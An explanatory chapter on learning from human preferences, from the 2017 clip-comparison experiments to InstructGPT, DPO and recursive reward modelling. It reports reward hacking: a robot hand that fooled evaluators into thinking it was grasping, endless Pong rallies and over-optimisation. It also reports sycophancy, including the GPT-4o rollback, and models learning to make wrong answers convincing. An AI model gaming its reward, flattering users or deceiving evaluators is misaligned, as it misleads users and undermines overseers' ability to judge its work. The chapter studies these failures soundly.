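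Christiano and his coauthors brought this approach to deep RL. Their agents took dozens of joint measurements or a screen image as input, and most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The two clips in a comparison could start from different states, which matters because a robot or a game can't always be reset to an earlier state. Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole runs. Christiano and his coauthors used clips of one or two seconds, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

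### The training loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment.
2. A program picks two clips of its behaviour and shows them side by side. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", which takes three to five seconds on average.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights to predict the person's choices. It ignores the pairs marked "can't tell".
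4. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the agent to earn more of the predicted reward. The researchers used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots.

In practice all of this runs at the same time, so the person is always judging fairly recent behaviour.

The reward model gives a number to every time step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals of those numbers over the first and second clips. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

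P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, P is e²/(e² + e), or about 73 percent. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this formula for paired comparisons in 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict who will win.

Training reduces the loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.31. If the person picks the second, it is −log 0.269 = 1.31. A tie counts as half of each, or 0.81. The less likely the model thought the choice was, the more training corrects the two totals. Here the correction is 2.7 times as large when the person picks the second clip as when they pick the first.

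People sometimes press the wrong key, however large the difference between the clips. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which limits the damage one slip can do:

| Predicted totals | Person picks | Loss with the plain formula | Loss if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | First | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 1 | Second | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 11 and 1 | Second | 10.00 | 2.99 |

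An Atari clip has 25 time steps, and the person judges the clip as a whole. The reward model has to infer which steps affected the judgment from what the preferred clips have in common. It can't learn an absolute level of reward from comparisons, because adding the same amount to every step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The researchers therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero.

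They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. The program showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. But it lacks that theory's main safety feature, an agent that accounts for its uncertainty about the reward when it acts. The differences among the models' predictions affect only which clips people see, and the agent maximises the average prediction as if it were certain. It therefore has none of the reasons to let a person stop it that the agent in the off-switch game has.

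### Backflips, robots and Atari games

The best-known result is a backflip by the simulated one-legged hopper. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and the agent trained on that function flipped less elegantly.

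| Task | Comparisons | Who compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 900 | The researchers | Flipped repeatedly, landing upright |
| Two-legged runner moving on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned it |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | The researchers | Mostly kept level, but changes of background confused it |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors, except on two tasks | Usually close to RL with the true reward |
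| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Varied widely |

The robot and Atari tasks have known rewards, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to evaluate it. They also removed other hints by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and no longer ending episodes when a robot fell over, since an agent could infer from an early ending that something went wrong.

On the robot tasks, the researchers also used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, as a well-chosen shaping bonus does. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the four-legged "ant", where they were better. The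 researchers had told the contractors to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn.

The Atari games were the seven on which DQN was first tested. Agents trained on the program's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on Beam Rider and Pong, took longer to do so on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually performed similarly or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, they failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. On Enduro, they beat A3C because people gave credit for getting closer to the car in front, whereas the game gives points only for passing it.

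Each result with human feedback comes from one training run, and Henderson and colleagues showed the same year how misleading a single run can be. Three of the developers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout, but the paper described the improvement on Breakout as substantial.

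The saving in human effort is much clearer. An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, but the 5,500 pairs of clips that a person compared contained at most 275,000 of those steps, or about half a percent. Judging every step would have taken a person hundreds of hours. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

### Which parts mattered

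Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. Comparing single frames instead of clips made the robot agents perform much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand what they were looking at. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips that were long enough to justify that time.

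They also tried training the reward model on each clip's true total reward, as if a person had scored the clips instead of choosing between them. On robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards vary so much in size that their totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards had been clipped to a common size, neither method was consistently better. Selecting clips on which the reward models disagreed helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks did worse than selecting at random.

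The most serious failure came when people made all their comparisons at the start. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explained that an agent keeps reaching situations nobody has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model predicts too high a reward for one of these situations, training pushes the agent toward it. With continuing feedback, a person would soon see the endless rallies and prefer other behavior.

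Borja Ibarz and colleagues, from the same two laboratories, showed this more directly in 2018. They took a fully trained reward model for an Atari game, froze it and trained a new agent on it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

OpenAI's announcement describes a different failure, which does not appear in the paper. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. New comparisons could not correct this, because the reward model was accurately predicting the person's judgement, which was wrong. The researchers were able to fix the problem because they knew the evaluators had misjudged depth. They added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

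### From robots to language models

Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results so far covered only very simple environments. Two years later, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2. A person picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and PPO trains the language model to write answers with higher scores.

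In the first attempts, a model asked to summarise articles mostly copied whole sentences, probably because contractors could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate. In another experiment, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told contractors to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, and the researchers found out only after training had finished.

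Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = score − β log [ π(answer) / π₀(answer) ]

π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model now. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the same measure of change that TRPO limits at each step. It matters because developers usually collect comparisons of text in batches and then train on a frozen reward model, which is how the Pong agent went wrong. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answer that people have judged.

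In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They used the comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 61 percent of the time people preferred its summaries to those the posters had written. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

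InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, extended the method to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so this used their time efficiently. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But the contractors had put helpfulness first when they ranked the training answers, and the models often followed harmful instructions too. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in a similar way.

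Developers have since changed both who makes the comparisons and how they use them. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", in which a language model decides which of two answers is less harmful by a list of written principles, while people still judge helpfulness. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford removed the separate reward model. With the penalty above, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(score/β). Turning this around gives

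score = β log [ π(answer) / π₀(answer) ] + a constant

and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. One can therefore put the right-hand side straight into the formula for P and fit the language model itself to people's choices. This is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

By 2025, rewards for checkable answers had become central to training models in mathematics and programming, but most of what people ask for has no checkable answer. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 combined checks on reasoning problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In May 2025, Anthropic also listed human feedback among its training methods for Claude Opus 4.

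Researchers are still developing methods that learn from comparisons of behaviour clips. *PAWS* (2026) addresses a mismatch already present in 2017, when the reward model learned from judgements of whole clips but the agent trained on the model's reward estimates for single steps. PAWS updates the policy on whole clips instead. *SP3O* (2026) uses no reward model. It estimates from people's preferences how much the returns of two clips differ and updates the policy accordingly.

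### Too much of a good score

Stiennon and colleagues found that when they trained too hard against the reward model, people began to like the summaries less, even though the predicted scores kept rising. In October 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect, known as over-optimisation. Using people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against those smaller models, and scored the answers with the gold model.

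The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, which measures how strong the selection is. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the penalty above.) Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25:

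| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

When selecting from up to about 150 answers, a higher predicted score also means a better answer. With more answers, selection increasingly picks ones whose scores are mistakenly high. Training with PPO produced a similar rise and fall in quality, described by d(α − β log d) instead of the first formula.

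Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, so increasing both can partly reduce over-optimisation. The penalty for moving away from the original model helped less than its wide use suggests. In these experiments it acted like stopping training early, and gave no better gold score at the same distance from the original model. The curves measure only the gap between a reward model and the gold model that stood in for people, so they leave out the mistakes people make.

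### Answers people like

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that five leading AI assistants were often sycophantic: they changed a correct answer when the user questioned it, or gave feedback that matched the user's opinion. In an existing set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen, so a reward model that accurately predicted those choices would reward agreement.

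OpenAI had to withdraw a model for this reason in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, praised users' poor ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to roll it back three days later. It said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes, it said, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because automatic tests and trials with users had given good results.

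Flattery is easy to spot once someone looks for it, but RLHF can also teach models to make wrong answers more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied two tasks that people find hard to judge, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes for each answer. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some incorrect programs passed the simple tests that a person in a hurry would think of. Evaluators with more time would presumably catch more of these errors, but they would also cost more, and the low cost of judgements was what made the method practical.

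### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to train agents on tasks that nobody can judge unaided. A person first trains a simple agent with ordinary reward modelling. That agent then helps the person judge the work of a second, more capable agent, which in turn helps the person judge a third.

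"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an agent to do it using a reward learned from human comparisons. With the assistants' reports, a person can compare two novels in much less time.

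Leike and his coauthors stated openly that the proposal assumes that a reward model can learn what people want accurately enough and that judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption is almost certainly true for some problems. Finding a route that visits every city on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. There is no such quick check for a novel or a research paper. The 2018 paper also gives yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging an answer is as hard as working it out. It proposes asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write. Wen's results are a reason for caution, because a model trained on people's approval may learn to write convincing explanations whether or not they are right.

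Nobody knows whether mistakes would build up from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent adds errors to 5 percent of the judgements it supports and none are corrected. After ten agents, only about 60 percent would still be sound. If each new round caught half of the errors it inherited, the error rate would level off at about 10 percent. Leike and colleagues hoped to limit the buildup in this way by training some agents to look for the mistakes of others, but left the question open. The person dividing up the work also has to leave nothing out. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the writing agent has no reason to make it do so.

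Later experiments tested parts of the idea. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. The summaries were mostly sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5 percent of books. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in a summary when a model wrote criticisms of it for them. Both results are encouraging for one round of assistance, but people could still check the summaries by reading the original text, so neither shows that a long chain of assistants would stay reliable on work that no person could check.

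### Safety research that made a product

The 2017 researchers presented their method as safety work, and OpenAI called it a step towards safe AI. The method addresses the previous section's problem, because nobody has to write a reward that might turn out to be wrong. It also made language models far more useful, and ChatGPT's success brought a great deal of money and competition into AI. Critics within the safety community have argued that this shortened the time available to solve the harder problems.

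Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing that researchers could hardly study the harder problems before the simplest method was in place, and that others would soon have developed it anyway. The second argument has some historical support, since at least three groups were training agents on human preferences by 2012. But how much the work affected the pace of AI remains a guess, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without InstructGPT.

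The method's usefulness was intended. Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that safe training methods must not cost more or work worse than the alternatives, or developers will have a reason to avoid them. A method that meets this condition will tend to spread and make AI more profitable. The InstructGPT results show how hard it is to separate gains in safety from gains in usefulness, since the same training made the model follow instructions better and make fewer things up.

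As a safety method, RLHF works best on faults that people can see. It might have failed to correct even the CoastRunners boat, depending on what the evaluators saw. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip, and a two-second clip of a boat hitting three targets could easily look better than one of a boat sailing along an empty stretch of the course. A longer clip would have shown the boat going round in circles. But longer clips would not be enough to correct an agent that behaves well only where people can see it.
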